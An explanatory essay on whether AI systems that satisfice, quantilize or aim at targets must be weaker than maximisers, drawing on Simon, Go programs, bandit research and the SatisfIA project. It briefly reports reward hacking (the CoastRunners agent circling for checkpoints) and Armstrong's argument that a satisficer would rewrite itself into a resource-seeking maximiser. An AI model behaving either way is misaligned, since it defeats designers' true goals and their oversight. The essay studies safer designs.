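# Whether AI systems that do not maximise are necessarily weak

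## What it means not to maximise, and why it is thought to make a system weak

Many AI systems work by maximisation. Their designers choose a number that stands for success, such as points in a game or the rating people give an answer, and train or program the system to make that number as high as possible. A smaller body of research studies systems that instead stop once a result passes a threshold, aim at a target value, or stay close to what a trusted person or an earlier system would have done. The motive is mostly safety. A single number rarely captures everything the designers care about, and a system that maximises it may do serious damage to whatever it leaves out. The standard objection to systems that do not maximise is that they must be weak.

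A "weak" system can be one that scores low on the measure its designers gave it, or one that does badly at what they actually wanted. People who call non-maximising systems weak often go from one meaning to the other, and much of the dispute depends on whether that step is justified.

### Simon's satisficing

The idea of stopping at a good enough option is older than AI safety and comes from the study of offices and firms. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, finds that it first appeared in Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, which revised economists' view of administrative choice as maximising.

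Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, formalised the idea. The economics of the day described a chooser who can assign a pay-off to every possible outcome and rank them all. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when making complex choices. He proposed a simpler scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and called the boundary between them the "aspiration level", a term from psychology. The chooser looks at options one after another and takes the first that reaches this level. In 1956 Simon called this satisficing, a word usually explained as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

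Simon's main example is the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 or more as acceptable, offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both pass this test, although anyone would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that rating offers only as acceptable or unacceptable loses little where extra money matters less and less beyond some point. The seller's threshold, or aspiration level, also rises when good offers come easily and falls when they are scarce, so the search tends to end in a sale.

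Simon wanted to save computation. He roughly estimated that a middle-game chess position allows about 10^24 legal lines of play over the next eight moves by each player. In two such positions, he picked a move that might lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if one of them refuted it. This routine required examining fewer than 100 lines in each position. The comparison covers only two positions and doesn't measure how good the chosen moves were. It still bears on whether satisficers are weak, because nobody can examine 10^24 lines, and a maximiser that tried would never finish its search and so would not beat a satisficer.

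How much a satisficer gives up depends on where the threshold is set. In an appendix, Simon showed that the best acceptance price for the house on each day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and setting the best prices from then on. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that the house must be sold by the third day. On the third day the seller takes any offer, which brings $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept only offers above $15,000. Half of all offers exceed that threshold, and these average $17,500. In the other half of cases the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average. The expected price at the start of the second day is therefore $16,250, which becomes the threshold for the first day. A seller who follows these thresholds takes the first acceptable offer and still gets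 the highest expected price that any rule could bring. But calculating them requires the full probability distribution of future offers. Simon thought that people instead start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as they see what offers come in.

The difference between satisficing and optimising also disappears in an even simpler case. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions, each with its own fixed probability of paying off. If the best action pays off 60% of the time and the second best 50%, only the best meets a threshold of 55%, so satisficing means optimising. Like the house seller, an agent has to know a fair amount about the pay-offs to set such a threshold.

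### One orchard, four designs

The designs are easiest to compare when they all face the same task. A post titled *aspiration based q learning* uses an apple harvest, and its example can be extended. Suppose a harvesting robot has four plans. Picking the nearest trees yields 60 apples in expectation (that is, on average), picking all the low branches yields 110, bringing ladders yields 180, and stripping the neighbour's orchard as well yields 400.

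| Design | Task | How it decides | Plan it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | As many apples as possible | Searches for the plan with the highest expected harvest | The neighbour's orchard (400) |
| Satisficer | At least 100 apples | Accepts any plan whose expected harvest reaches 100 | The low branches (110), if it tries the easiest plans first |
| Aspiration-based agent | 100 apples in expectation | Looks for a plan, or a random mixture of plans, whose expected harvest is 100 | For example, the low branches with probability 80% and the nearest trees with probability 20% |
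| Partial optimiser | Many apples, but with limited selection | Compares only a few plans, or picks at random among the better plans that human pickers use | Most likely the ladders (180) |

None of the three alternatives to the maximiser is safe by definition. The satisficer accepts 400 apples as readily as 110, so it goes to the neighbour's orchard if it considers that option first. The aspiration-based agent could also reach an average of 100 by raiding that orchard with a probability of about 12% and picking the nearest trees otherwise. All three designs have slack, meaning that several plans satisfy the task and the designer can use a further rule to choose among them, whereas a maximiser with a single best plan leaves no room for such a rule.

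Satisficing is easy to confuse with aiming at a target, since Simon's threshold was already called an aspiration level. SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, distinguishes the two by whether more is better. A satisficer has a score that it would be good to increase, but it stops short because the score is imperfect or further search takes too much effort. An aspiration-based agent has only a range to hit. The project's example is a climate-management system that must keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, where nobody wants either quantity pushed to an extreme. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version, in which an agent starts out as a kind of satisficer when there is only one quantity and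 the acceptable range runs from a floor up to the highest attainable value.

### Why the definition has to mention the procedure

Every behaviour maximises some function. Whatever a robot does, we can define a function that gives 1 to that action and 0 to all others, and the robot will have maximised it. The same is true of a stone lying in the grass. Someone who says that satisficers are "really" maximisers may mean only this. The claim is then true but useless for predicting what a system will do next, because we can write down the function only after seeing what the system did.

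The term maximiser has to describe how a system reaches its decisions. A maximiser takes a score, searches for the option with the highest expected value of that score and outputs that option. The search is required, but it may be approximate. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon draws a similar distinction for human choice, between judging behaviour by whether it suits the goal and the circumstances and judging it by the deliberation that produced it.

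A subtler version of the same objection is that the satisficer is just maximising a different score, such as 1 if the robot brings home at least 100 apples and 0 if it brings fewer. Whether that is true depends on what the satisficer checks. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a system that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine in expectation. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected number is at least nine and it stops. A system that tries to maximise the probability of having at least nine would keep counting the paperclips it already has, because 99% is better than 90% and 99.9% is better still. The two goals sound similar, but the second gives a system much more reason to acquire resources. A reader of *aspiration based q learning* raised the same worry about aspiration-based agents, that a powerful one would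 keep trying to make its target more certain. The reply was that the algorithm looks for a policy whose expected return equals the target, rather than maximising the chance of hitting it.

Leaving out the procedure also leads people to confuse maximising during training with maximising in use. Training is a search in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of parameters to improve a score on the training data. The trained system may do no searching and simply produce the action or next word that its parameters make likely. Conversely, engineers can train a model to imitate people, with no reward to maximise, and then have it write a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score.

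Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that people routinely make the mistake of believing that a model trained to optimise an objective does in fact optimise it. They call this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They divide the shortfall into three errors, which arise because the model may be too small to represent the best solution, the training data are a finite sample of the world, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters. The assumption fails if any of these errors is above zero, and in practice all of them are. The argument is sound, but it establishes only that trained models miss the exact optimum. Even a tiny miss violates the assumption, so the argument does not settle whether a given model behaves much like a maximiser.

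Whether a system maximises depends on which quantity and which stage of its decision one means. The agent that Dima and colleagues designed does not maximise any of the quantities in its task. At each step, though, it picks one action freely and others that can pull the expected total back towards the target, then solves a small optimisation problem to make the probability of the freely chosen action as large as possible. This is a maximisation, even though the agent is rightly called non-maximising with respect to its task. Simon's seller could likewise be maximising the sale price minus the cost of waiting, if the seller knew that cost, but Simon's central point was that people generally do not know it.

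### The score and the wish

The true objective is what the designers or users want, most of which nobody has written down. In the orchard it includes sound fruit, healthy trees and good relations between the farmer and the neighbour. The proxy, or metric, is the measurable score the system gets instead, here the number of apples. Maier and colleagues think some gap between the two is unavoidable for general-purpose systems, because a learning algorithm needs an explicit function, while human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many cases open. Their stock example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards, and never finished the race. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high proxy score in a way that defeats the true objective.

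A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, either by fixing one action or by giving odds for several. Some designs start from a policy that people already trust, such as the way human apple pickers act on an ordinary day. The actions that policy would produce, with their odds, form the base distribution. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of this distribution. Human pickers hardly ever strip the neighbour's orchard, so a system that draws from their actions will rarely do so.

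Optimisation pressure is how hard a procedure selects for a high proxy score. Maier and colleagues model it by keeping only the candidates in the top fraction of proxy scores and shrinking that fraction towards zero. Drawing several answers from a model and keeping the highest-scoring one works similarly. The best of ten draws ranks on average at about the top tenth of the model's possible answers, and the best of a thousand at about the top thousandth. Pressure therefore comes in degrees, and a procedure that searches without limit for the highest score applies the most. Much of what researchers propose as non-maximising amounts to applying less pressure than that.

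### The argument for weakness

With these terms in place, the complaint that non-maximisers must be weak comes apart into four steps.

1. A system that does not maximise a metric scores lower on it than a system that does.
2. A lower score means worse results at what the designers want.
3. A capable satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser, so strong systems that do not maximise will not last.
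4. Developers and markets will favour maximisers, so other designs will lose ground even where they work.

Step 1 is about the proxy alone. If two systems have the same options, the same knowledge and enough time to search, then by definition neither can score higher in expectation than a maximiser. The definition doesn't determine the size of the gap. In the orchard, a satisficer that picks the low branches falls 290 apples short, while one that finds the 400-apple plan first loses nothing. Proofs and worked calculations of the lost score are relevant to this step, as are comparisons in which both systems have the same limited amount of computation, because in cases like Simon's chess positions there isn't enough time to search.

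Step 2 needs different evidence, because a gap in score, however large, does not by itself show whether the designers got less of what they wanted. Finding out requires experiments that measure both the proxy and the true objective, or something much closer to it, repeatedly as optimisation pressure rises. Mathematical results on how the proxy and the true objective diverge under selection are also relevant, as are the guarantees that quantilizers and similar designs offer when the proxy is wrong.

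Step 3 concerns stability. Armstrong's version is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would have reason to become a maximiser. One can test the logic by writing out the decision rule and checking whether it requires, permits or forbids the rewrite, and one can also look for such changes in real systems. Neither kind of evidence depends on step 2, because a system could well turn itself into a maximiser and serve its designers worse as a result.

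Step 4 is a claim about people and institutions, so evidence for it has to come from models of competition and from what companies build and customers buy. It is less closely tied to step 2 than it seems, because buyers who judge systems by benchmark scores might favour maximisers even when the extra score brings no benefit, while buyers who have used the systems for a year might not. Maier and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies are pursuing systems that act with increasing autonomy, which they attribute to the systems' economic, scientific and military potential. That is evidence of demand for autonomy, which does not require maximising. A robot told to bring in at least 100 apples a day can work a whole season unsupervised. Demand for autonomy therefore supports step 4 only if maximisers are better autonomous workers, or if buyers believe they are.

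## How much score a system gives up by not maximising

Step 1 of the argument for weakness does not establish how much score a system gives up by not maximising. The loss can range from almost none of the maximiser's score to almost all of it. To isolate this loss, suppose the metric has no errors for hard selection to exploit, so every extra point is worth having.

### The loss depends on how values are spread

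Given a million options, a maximiser checks all of them and takes the best. A system that picks at random from the top 1% chooses like a quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers. They give up some score for that safety, and how much depends on how scores are distributed across the options.

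Suppose there are a million options, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top 1% score between 0.99 and 1, so a system that picks from them at random scores 0.995 on average. A maximiser picks the best option, which scores about 0.999999, or about half a percent more.

If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the top 1% starts at 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and a random pick from it averages about 2.7. The maximiser's choice, the best of a million options, averages about 4.9. If the scores were men's heights, with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the random pick would be about 194 cm tall and the maximiser's choice about 209 cm.

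The gap is much larger when the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that a few options are vastly better than the rest. In a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5, for example, the share of options that score above x is x^−1.5. The top 1% therefore starts at 100^(2/3), or about 21.5. With this exponent, the average score above any cut-off is three times the cut-off, so a random pick from the top 1% scores about 65 on average. One option in a million scores above (10^6)^(2/3) = 10,000, so the best of a million options typically scores near 10,000.

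| Spread of scores | Average option | Random pick from the top 1% | Typical best of a million | Share of the maximiser's gain over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | nearly 1 | 99% |
| Normal, in standard deviations | 0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 55% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 3 | 65 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

So how much score a non-maximiser loses depends on the task. The fastest routes across a town probably resemble the uniform case, since several are almost equally fast. Start-up investments look more like the Pareto case, so an investor who picks at random from the top 1% misses most of the possible gain.

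The comparison also leaves out effort. A system that knows the cut-off finds an option in the top 1% after 100 tries on average, whereas the maximiser needs a million. That is 10,000 times the work for less than twice the score on the bell curve, but about 150 times the score on the Pareto spread, which may well be worth it if each try takes little effort.

### When nothing short of the solution counts

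The worst case for a random pick is a task with no partial success. For example, if a lock has a 12-digit code, one of the 10^12 possible codes scores 1 and the rest score 0. A blind guess has a one in 10^12 chance of opening it. Keeping the top 1% leaves 10^10 codes, which are the right one and almost ten billion wrong ones included arbitrarily, since all wrong codes tie. A random pick from these has a one in 10^10 chance, which is a hundred times better than a blind guess but still useless. A maximiser that can work out the scores opens the lock every time.

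If the only way to score a code is to type it in, finding the best one means trying them, and trying the full set at one per second would take about 32,000 years. A maximiser with a single try and no clues does no better than a random pick. Picking at random loses score when the system could have worked out the answer. This can happen with factoring a large number or finding a mathematical proof, because a candidate either works or doesn't and a computer can check it quickly.

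Satisficers do not have this problem, because only the right code meets a threshold above 0. A satisficer searches until it finds that code and gives up no score. Partial feedback would help the random picker. If the lock clicks at each correct digit, a system that keeps the best tenth of the options for each digit will open it, although those 12 choices together amount to selecting one code in 10^12.

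### A threshold can be set high

A satisficer's threshold can be high or low by definition. If its task is to beat the world champion at Go, it must play well enough to do that. People who call satisficers weak tend to imagine a low threshold, like the 100 apples in the orchard.

The same holds for the million options. Suppose the threshold is so high that only about ten of them reach it. A satisficer that picks one of these ten at random averages about 4.5 standard deviations on the bell curve, against 4.9 for the maximiser. On the Pareto spread it averages roughly 6,500, instead of 65 with the 1% cut-off. Most of the loss in the table came from stopping at 1%, and a stricter cut-off recovers much of it. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* proves a comparable result for agents that aim at an exact target. Its algorithm meets the target in expectation whenever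 the target is feasible.

A satisficer's threshold can be raised, which is a good reply to the claim that satisficers *cannot* score high, but a higher threshold leaves fewer acceptable options. With ten instead of ten thousand, the designer has much less room to add a further rule, such as a preference for the least disruptive plan. If only the best option passes, whatever safety the slack provided is gone, and if no option passes, a simple satisficer never stops searching.

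#### What Go programs maximise

In Go, two players surround territory on a board, and the one with more points at the end wins. AlphaGo, made by the company DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program was trained with a reward of +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one, so a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by forty.

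In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by half a point (Google, *Day 1*, 2017). DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explained that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

Whether AlphaGo counts as a satisficer depends on which quantity is considered. It does not maximise points, and programs of its type are known to play endgame moves that give points away, but it approximately maximises its probability of winning. Training raised its expected result, and during play it explores many continuations, favouring those with high estimated value, and plays the move it has explored most. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by half a point over a 98% chance of winning by forty. In this respect, it resembles Armstrong's system that keeps recounting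 its paperclips.

AlphaGo thus shows that a system can give no weight to points beyond the threshold and still play at the very top level. It leaves open how well a program would play if it aimed only for a 60% chance of winning.

A Go program that maximises points would probably not play better, because it would accept a lower chance of winning for a larger expected margin. Suppose one move leads to a half-point win 90% of the time and a half-point loss otherwise, for an expected margin of +0.4. Another leads to a 40-point win 30% of the time and a 10-point loss otherwise, for an expected margin of +5. A program that maximises the expected margin takes the second move and usually loses. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) gives this kind of trade as the reason rewarding the score difference leads to weaker play, and *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) confirms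 that a player can have a positive expected margin and less than an even chance of winning.

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero to predict the margin of victory instead of the winner on a small 9×9 board. Training ended after 1.4 million games of self-play, when the program had stopped improving. It played competently but was weaker than a comparable program trained on wins and losses. It scored 48% against a version of that program rated around 3000 and 15.5% against one rated around 3500. A strong amateur then beat it 14 games to 1. Several times it lost from a balanced position because it tried to widen the margin instead of settling for a narrow win.

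This was one training run on a small board, and Pasqualini and colleagues say the program converged too early, so some of the weakness may come from the difficulty of learning to predict margins. The matches also measured wins, not points. But a program that loses 14 games out of 15 probably doesn't score more points overall either, which suggests that aiming directly at a quantity is not always the best way for an imperfect system to get more of it.

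Designers can also reward the score margin up to a limit. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, whose search maximises the value of winning plus a smaller term for the margin. This term levels off, so a very large lead adds little more than a comfortable one. KataGo's developers wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, where a program rewarded only for winning gains little from extra points once the result is clear.

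### Capable imitators

Pretrained language models are a more familiar example of systems that are capable without searching for a high score. Such a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and then writes by drawing each next piece from the probabilities it has learned. It can translate, summarise and write working code this way, without comparing whole answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

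The example has limits. Training maximises predictive accuracy, even if the trained model maximises nothing in use. Many of the people who wrote the training text were trying hard to get things right, so the model inherits the results of their effort. Most assistants people now use have also been trained further on rewards, so their abilities are not evidence of what imitation alone can achieve. There is also no particular reason to expect an imitator to surpass the best of what it imitates.

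AlphaGo's development gives a rare measurement of that last limit. Silver and colleagues first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the experts' moves 57% of the time. They then trained a copy further, through self-play, to win. The second network won more than 80% of games against the first, so imitation alone gave up a good deal of score. Maximising in training also mattered more than searching during play. The second network sampled its moves from learned probabilities, without looking ahead, and still won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

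AlphaGo's search worked better with moves suggested by the network trained to imitate people than with moves from the stronger network trained to win. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best move.

### What satisficing saves in search and learning

Unlike in the cases so far, a maximiser often doesn't know what each option is worth and can't easily find out, as in Simon's chess positions. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, compared models of choice on hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players, and found that the moves fit satisficing and contradict maximisation. This is evidence about how skilled people choose, but it doesn't show how many games they lose by choosing that way.

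Bandit problems give a precise way to measure how much reward a system loses while searching for the best option. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a learner chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, and learns an arm's reward only by pulling it. The usual measure of the loss is regret, the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, begin with a simple case in which each of K arms pays a fixed amount, and these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After t pulls, any method has at most a t/K chance of having found the best arm, so a thousand pulls among a million arms give at most a 0.1% chance. But a learner that tries the arms in order needs only about 1/ε pulls to find one within ε of the best. Finding an arm within 0.1 of the best takes about ten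 pulls, whether there are a thousand arms or a billion.

The paper compares two learners on this problem when K is very large. Thompson sampling, a popular method, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the evidence so far. Because the supply of untried arms is practically endless, a better one is always likely to exist, so Thompson sampling never returns to an arm and averages 0.5 per pull forever. The satisficing version settles on the first arm that pays at least 1−ε.

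To compare Thompson sampling with the satisficer, Russo and Van Roy discount later rewards, multiplying the weight by a factor α at each step. If α is 0.99, each reward counts 1% less than the one before, and the weights add up to 100. Thompson sampling falls short of the best reward by 0.5 on average at each step, for a total regret of 50. The satisficer with ε = 0.1 searches for about ten pulls, losing roughly 0.5 on each, and then keeps an arm that is on average 0.05 below the best. It loses about 5 in each phase, for a total regret of about 10. In general, the regret is 1/(2(1−α)) for Thompson sampling and at most 1/√(1−α) for the satisficer, so the satisficer's advantage grows without limit as α approaches 1 and later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones.

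This is consistent with the definition of a maximiser, because a system that perfectly maximised the total weighted reward would account for the reward lost while searching and would stop early too. The learner that does badly aims at the best *arm*, which people easily confuse with aiming at the best total. The size of the advantage from stopping early also depends on the values being evenly spread. With a Pareto spread, stopping early would give up far more reward, for the reasons in the table.

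A second line of work measures satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, pulling an arm that averages 0.6 adds 0.1 to the regret, while pulling one that averages 0.9 adds nothing and doesn't offset other shortfalls. Ordinary regret must generally grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, because the learner has to keep checking whether another arm is better. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) found that satisficing regret can stay finite if the learner need only be sufficiently confident, rather than certain, that an arm is good enough.

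*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) extends such results to problems with infinitely many arms. Its method, SELECT, first runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, then randomly picks one of the arms that algorithm pulled. It pulls this arm a set number of times, then keeps pulling it as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the threshold. If the estimate falls below the threshold, SELECT starts again with a longer search. With this method, the expected satisficing regret is constant, meaning that it stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs.

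The guarantee holds only if the arms' average payoffs do not change over time, the underlying bandit algorithm learns reasonably well, and the best arm lies above the threshold. With a finite number of arms, the constant grows roughly as the number of arms divided by the gap between the best arm's average payoff and the threshold. If the best arm averages 0.8, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.79 makes the constant about ten times as large, and at 0.8 the constant guarantee disappears. A high threshold is therefore still possible, but it requires more search. If no arm reaches the threshold, SELECT does about as well on ordinary regret as the algorithm it is built on. In a simulation of avocado pricing based on real sales data, SELECT beat the alternatives that Feng and colleagues tried, whether or not the threshold was attainable.

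A learner with constant satisficing regret can still lose a lot of score. If it settles on an arm averaging 0.7 when the best averages 0.8, it has no satisficing regret, but it gives up 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds. Ordinary regret is the fairer measure for step 1, which is about the score. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses ordinary regret to compare satisficing and optimising methods on the same measure.

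The constant also depends on the payoffs not changing. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that if the payoffs change even once, at a time the learner does not know, satisficing regret must in general grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An exception is when one arm is always good enough and no good arm ever turns bad. Logarithmic growth is still slow. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the logarithm, whereas the standard guarantees for learners that try to keep up with the best arm grow with the square root of the number of rounds, which rises about 32-fold. Part of this difference arises because those learners are compared with the best arm rather than with one that is good enough.

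Pulling an arm can also use up a limited resource as well as time. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, study this case, which includes an operator who has to keep a cloud service responsive with a fixed amount of computing. They obtain constant satisficing regret here as well, provided that the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds and that some mixture of arms meets the threshold without exceeding the budget. The method holds back part of the budget, because even a mixture that stays within it on average can exhaust it early through bad luck. An operator who insists on the fastest possible response in every period may use too much computing early on and have too little left to keep the service acceptably fast.

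## Agents that aim at a target instead of a maximum

Hitting a target is harder than clearing a threshold, because too much is as bad as too little. Much of the work on aspiration-based agents comes from SatisfIA, a Potsdam project in which Jobst Heitzig leads about 15 part-time volunteers. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) documents the project's results in a series of posts. The team began in 2023 with agents that learn by trial and error, but had trouble with the learning. It then switched to agents that plan with a model of their surroundings, which describes the possible results of each action and how likely they are.

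### How the agent passes its target along

Suppose a household robot has to bring home a certain number of apples on average. Before it sets out, it works backwards from the end of the trip and calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples still within reach for every action in every situation. It then does four things at each step.

1. It sets a target for each available action. If the current target lies within the action's range, the action gets that target. Otherwise it gets the nearest end of its range.
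2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between these two at random, with odds that make their targets average out to the current target.
4. It acts, sees where it has ended up, and sets a new target there. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new situation's range.

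In the project's example, the robot can walk to the market, take the bus or stay at home. If it walks, it always arrives before the market closes. The bus arrives in time on two trips out of three, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples.

| Action | Chance of reaching the market | Expected apples within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 100% | 3 to 6 |
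| Take the bus | 67% | 2 to 4 |
| Stay at home | 0% | 0 |

Suppose the target is 3.5 apples. This is within the ranges for both walking and taking the bus, so the robot can meet it either way. If it walks, it arrives at the market with a target of 3.5 and buys the second pack with probability 1/6. If it takes the bus, the target is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. At the market, where the range is 3 to 6, the same position gives a target of 5.25, so the robot buys the second pack with probability 3/4. By bus it reaches the market only two times in three, so it gets two thirds of 5.25 apples on average, which is 3.5.

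A simpler rule would reduce the target by whatever the robot has received so far. The bus ride brings no apples, so the target stays at 3.5 wherever the robot ends up. If the bus is late, the robot is back at home with no way to get any apples. If the bus is on time, it buys 3.5 on average. Over many trips, the robot averages 2.3 apples per trip, a third too few. Rescaling the target avoids this shortfall because the robot buys more on successful trips to make up for the failed ones.

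Good luck causes the same problem in reverse. In an example from *aspiration based q learning*, an agent with a target of 10 receives either 15 or 1 on its first step, with equal probability. If it receives 15, subtraction leaves a target of −5, but the agent cannot give anything back, so it finishes on 15. If it receives 1, it collects another 9 and finishes on 10. The average is 12.5, which is 2.5 above the target. When every action's outcome is certain, subtraction and rescaling give the same new target.

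On each trip the robot brings home zero, three or six apples, never 3.5. This may be good enough for a household that shops every week, because surpluses and shortages tend to even out and the household can set each week's target according to how many apples are left.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof that this algorithm meets its target in expectation assumes that the model gives the right probabilities, that the target is within the range reachable at the start, and that the task has a finite number of situations and never returns to an earlier one. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At the last decision, the agent sets its odds so that the expected result equals the target. Moving a target to the same relative position in a new range preserves averages, so if the agent will meet its target from every situation that could come next, it also meets its current target.

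This is relevant to step 1 of the argument for weakness. If the model is correct, the designer can set the target high, as with a satisficer's threshold, even at the top of the feasible range. For example, a robot with a target of six apples walks to the market and buys two packs, as a maximiser would.

Aiming at a target doesn't reduce the planning required, though. To find the top of each range, the agent has to work out how a maximiser would act, and to find the bottom, how a minimiser would. Simon's satisficer avoided this kind of calculation. According to the project, the designer could instead mark the ends of the ranges with two more moderate policies, which would keep the agent away from extreme actions but also shrink the set of targets it can reach.

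The designer can also ask for a range instead of a single number, say 19 to 23 apples, and much the same proof applies. A range gives the agent more ways to succeed. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent that starts as a satisficer may not stay one, because its target range tends to shrink as the task goes on and the top of the range can drop below the maximum. The agent then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

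### Several quantities at once

Most real tasks involve more than one quantity. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. This task has three metrics (apples, oranges and money spent), so the acceptable combinations form a region in three dimensions instead of a stretch of a line. The combinations the agent can reach also form a region, which may have too many corners to track exactly in a reasonable time.

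Their algorithm tracks a simpler shape inside that region, a triangle for two metrics or a triangular pyramid for three. Each corner is the expected result of one reference policy, so the agent needs one more reference policy than it has metrics. At each step, the agent moves a copy of its target region into the corresponding shape for each candidate action, shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit. It then mixes the candidate actions so that the average is inside the target region. The guarantee still holds as long as the target region overlaps the starting shape, and Dima and colleagues prove that suitable reference policies exist for every feasible target.

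The agent needs a modest amount of computation. Once it has its reference policies, the work for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for the simplest target regions, at most with the fourth power of the number of metrics. Going from three metrics to six therefore raises the upper limit on this work 16-fold. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model, which are combinations of a situation, an action and a possible next situation.

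Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies. In simulations on randomly generated tasks, the number of attempts grew roughly in line with the number of metrics. They calculate that if each attempt landed in a random direction from the target, an agent with d metrics would need 2d + 1 attempts on average, or seven for three metrics. An earlier method that learns by trial and error appears to need far more passes when the designer wants precision, because cutting the error to a tenth can take a hundred times as many passes.

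These figures apply to tasks that a computer can write out in full. Nobody can list every situation in a game of Go or a week of office work, so an exact maximiser fails there too. *Aspiration-based designs: Outlook* sketches a possible solution, in which the agent splits a large task into subtasks and gives each its own target. Dima and colleagues add that such targets arise even when the overall goal is to maximise something. A company that wants the highest possible profit still tells its warehouse to keep about 500 boxes in stock, so a maximiser that delegates also needs subordinates that can hit a target.

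### What happened when the agents had to learn

An agent without a model has to learn from experience what its actions are worth, and the aspiration-based designs did much less well in this setting. *aspiration based q learning* describes the attempt, which came out of a two-month internship in 2023. It was the intern's first project in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards.

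Q-learning is a standard method in that field. For each action, the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward it can expect from then on, and corrects this estimate after every step. A maximiser takes the action with the highest Q-value. In a version called DQN, a neural network produces the estimates. The intern modified these methods to aim at a target and tested the neural-network versions in three small environments: a repeated bandit problem with noisy rewards, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty room with an exit to find. The rewards were scaled so that a maximiser would earn a total of 1.

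The simplest version aimed at a fixed point, such as halfway, between the worst and the best available action at every step. Its weakness is that aiming halfway at every step doesn't necessarily earn half the maximum total. In one simple task, a maximiser earns 20 but an agent set to halfway earns 5. In the experiments, the total rose in a straight line with the setting on the bandit problem but seemed to follow a curve in the boat race. A designer who wanted a particular total would have to find the right setting by testing.

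The next version rescaled a target total at every step, as the planning algorithm does, except that the agent had to learn the ranges. Agents met their targets well only when the rule was close to plain subtraction, although in theory rescaling should work better than subtraction.

The trouble began early in training, when the Q-values were far too low. An agent that underestimates the value of its actions chooses the best ones to reach its target, and so overshoots. With subtraction, overshooting pushes the remaining target below zero, and the agent avoids rewards for the rest of the episode. In the bandit runs, the average total started well above the target and came down close to it as training went on. With pure rescaling, the new target depends on the agent's own estimates of the ranges and not on the reward it has just received, so errors in those estimates go uncorrected. As the agent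 stopped exploring at random, it got stuck with a policy that missed the target.

A third version trained two separate agents to supply the upper and lower ends of the ranges. After 100,000 steps in the boat race and the bandit problem, both agents had settled on their final behaviour, but their Q-values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction. This version still did poorly in the empty room. The intern suspected, but did not test, that the agent for the lower end had mostly learned about standing in a corner and the agent for the upper end about walking to the exit, so neither had good estimates for the situations in between.

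### Ranking is easier than measuring

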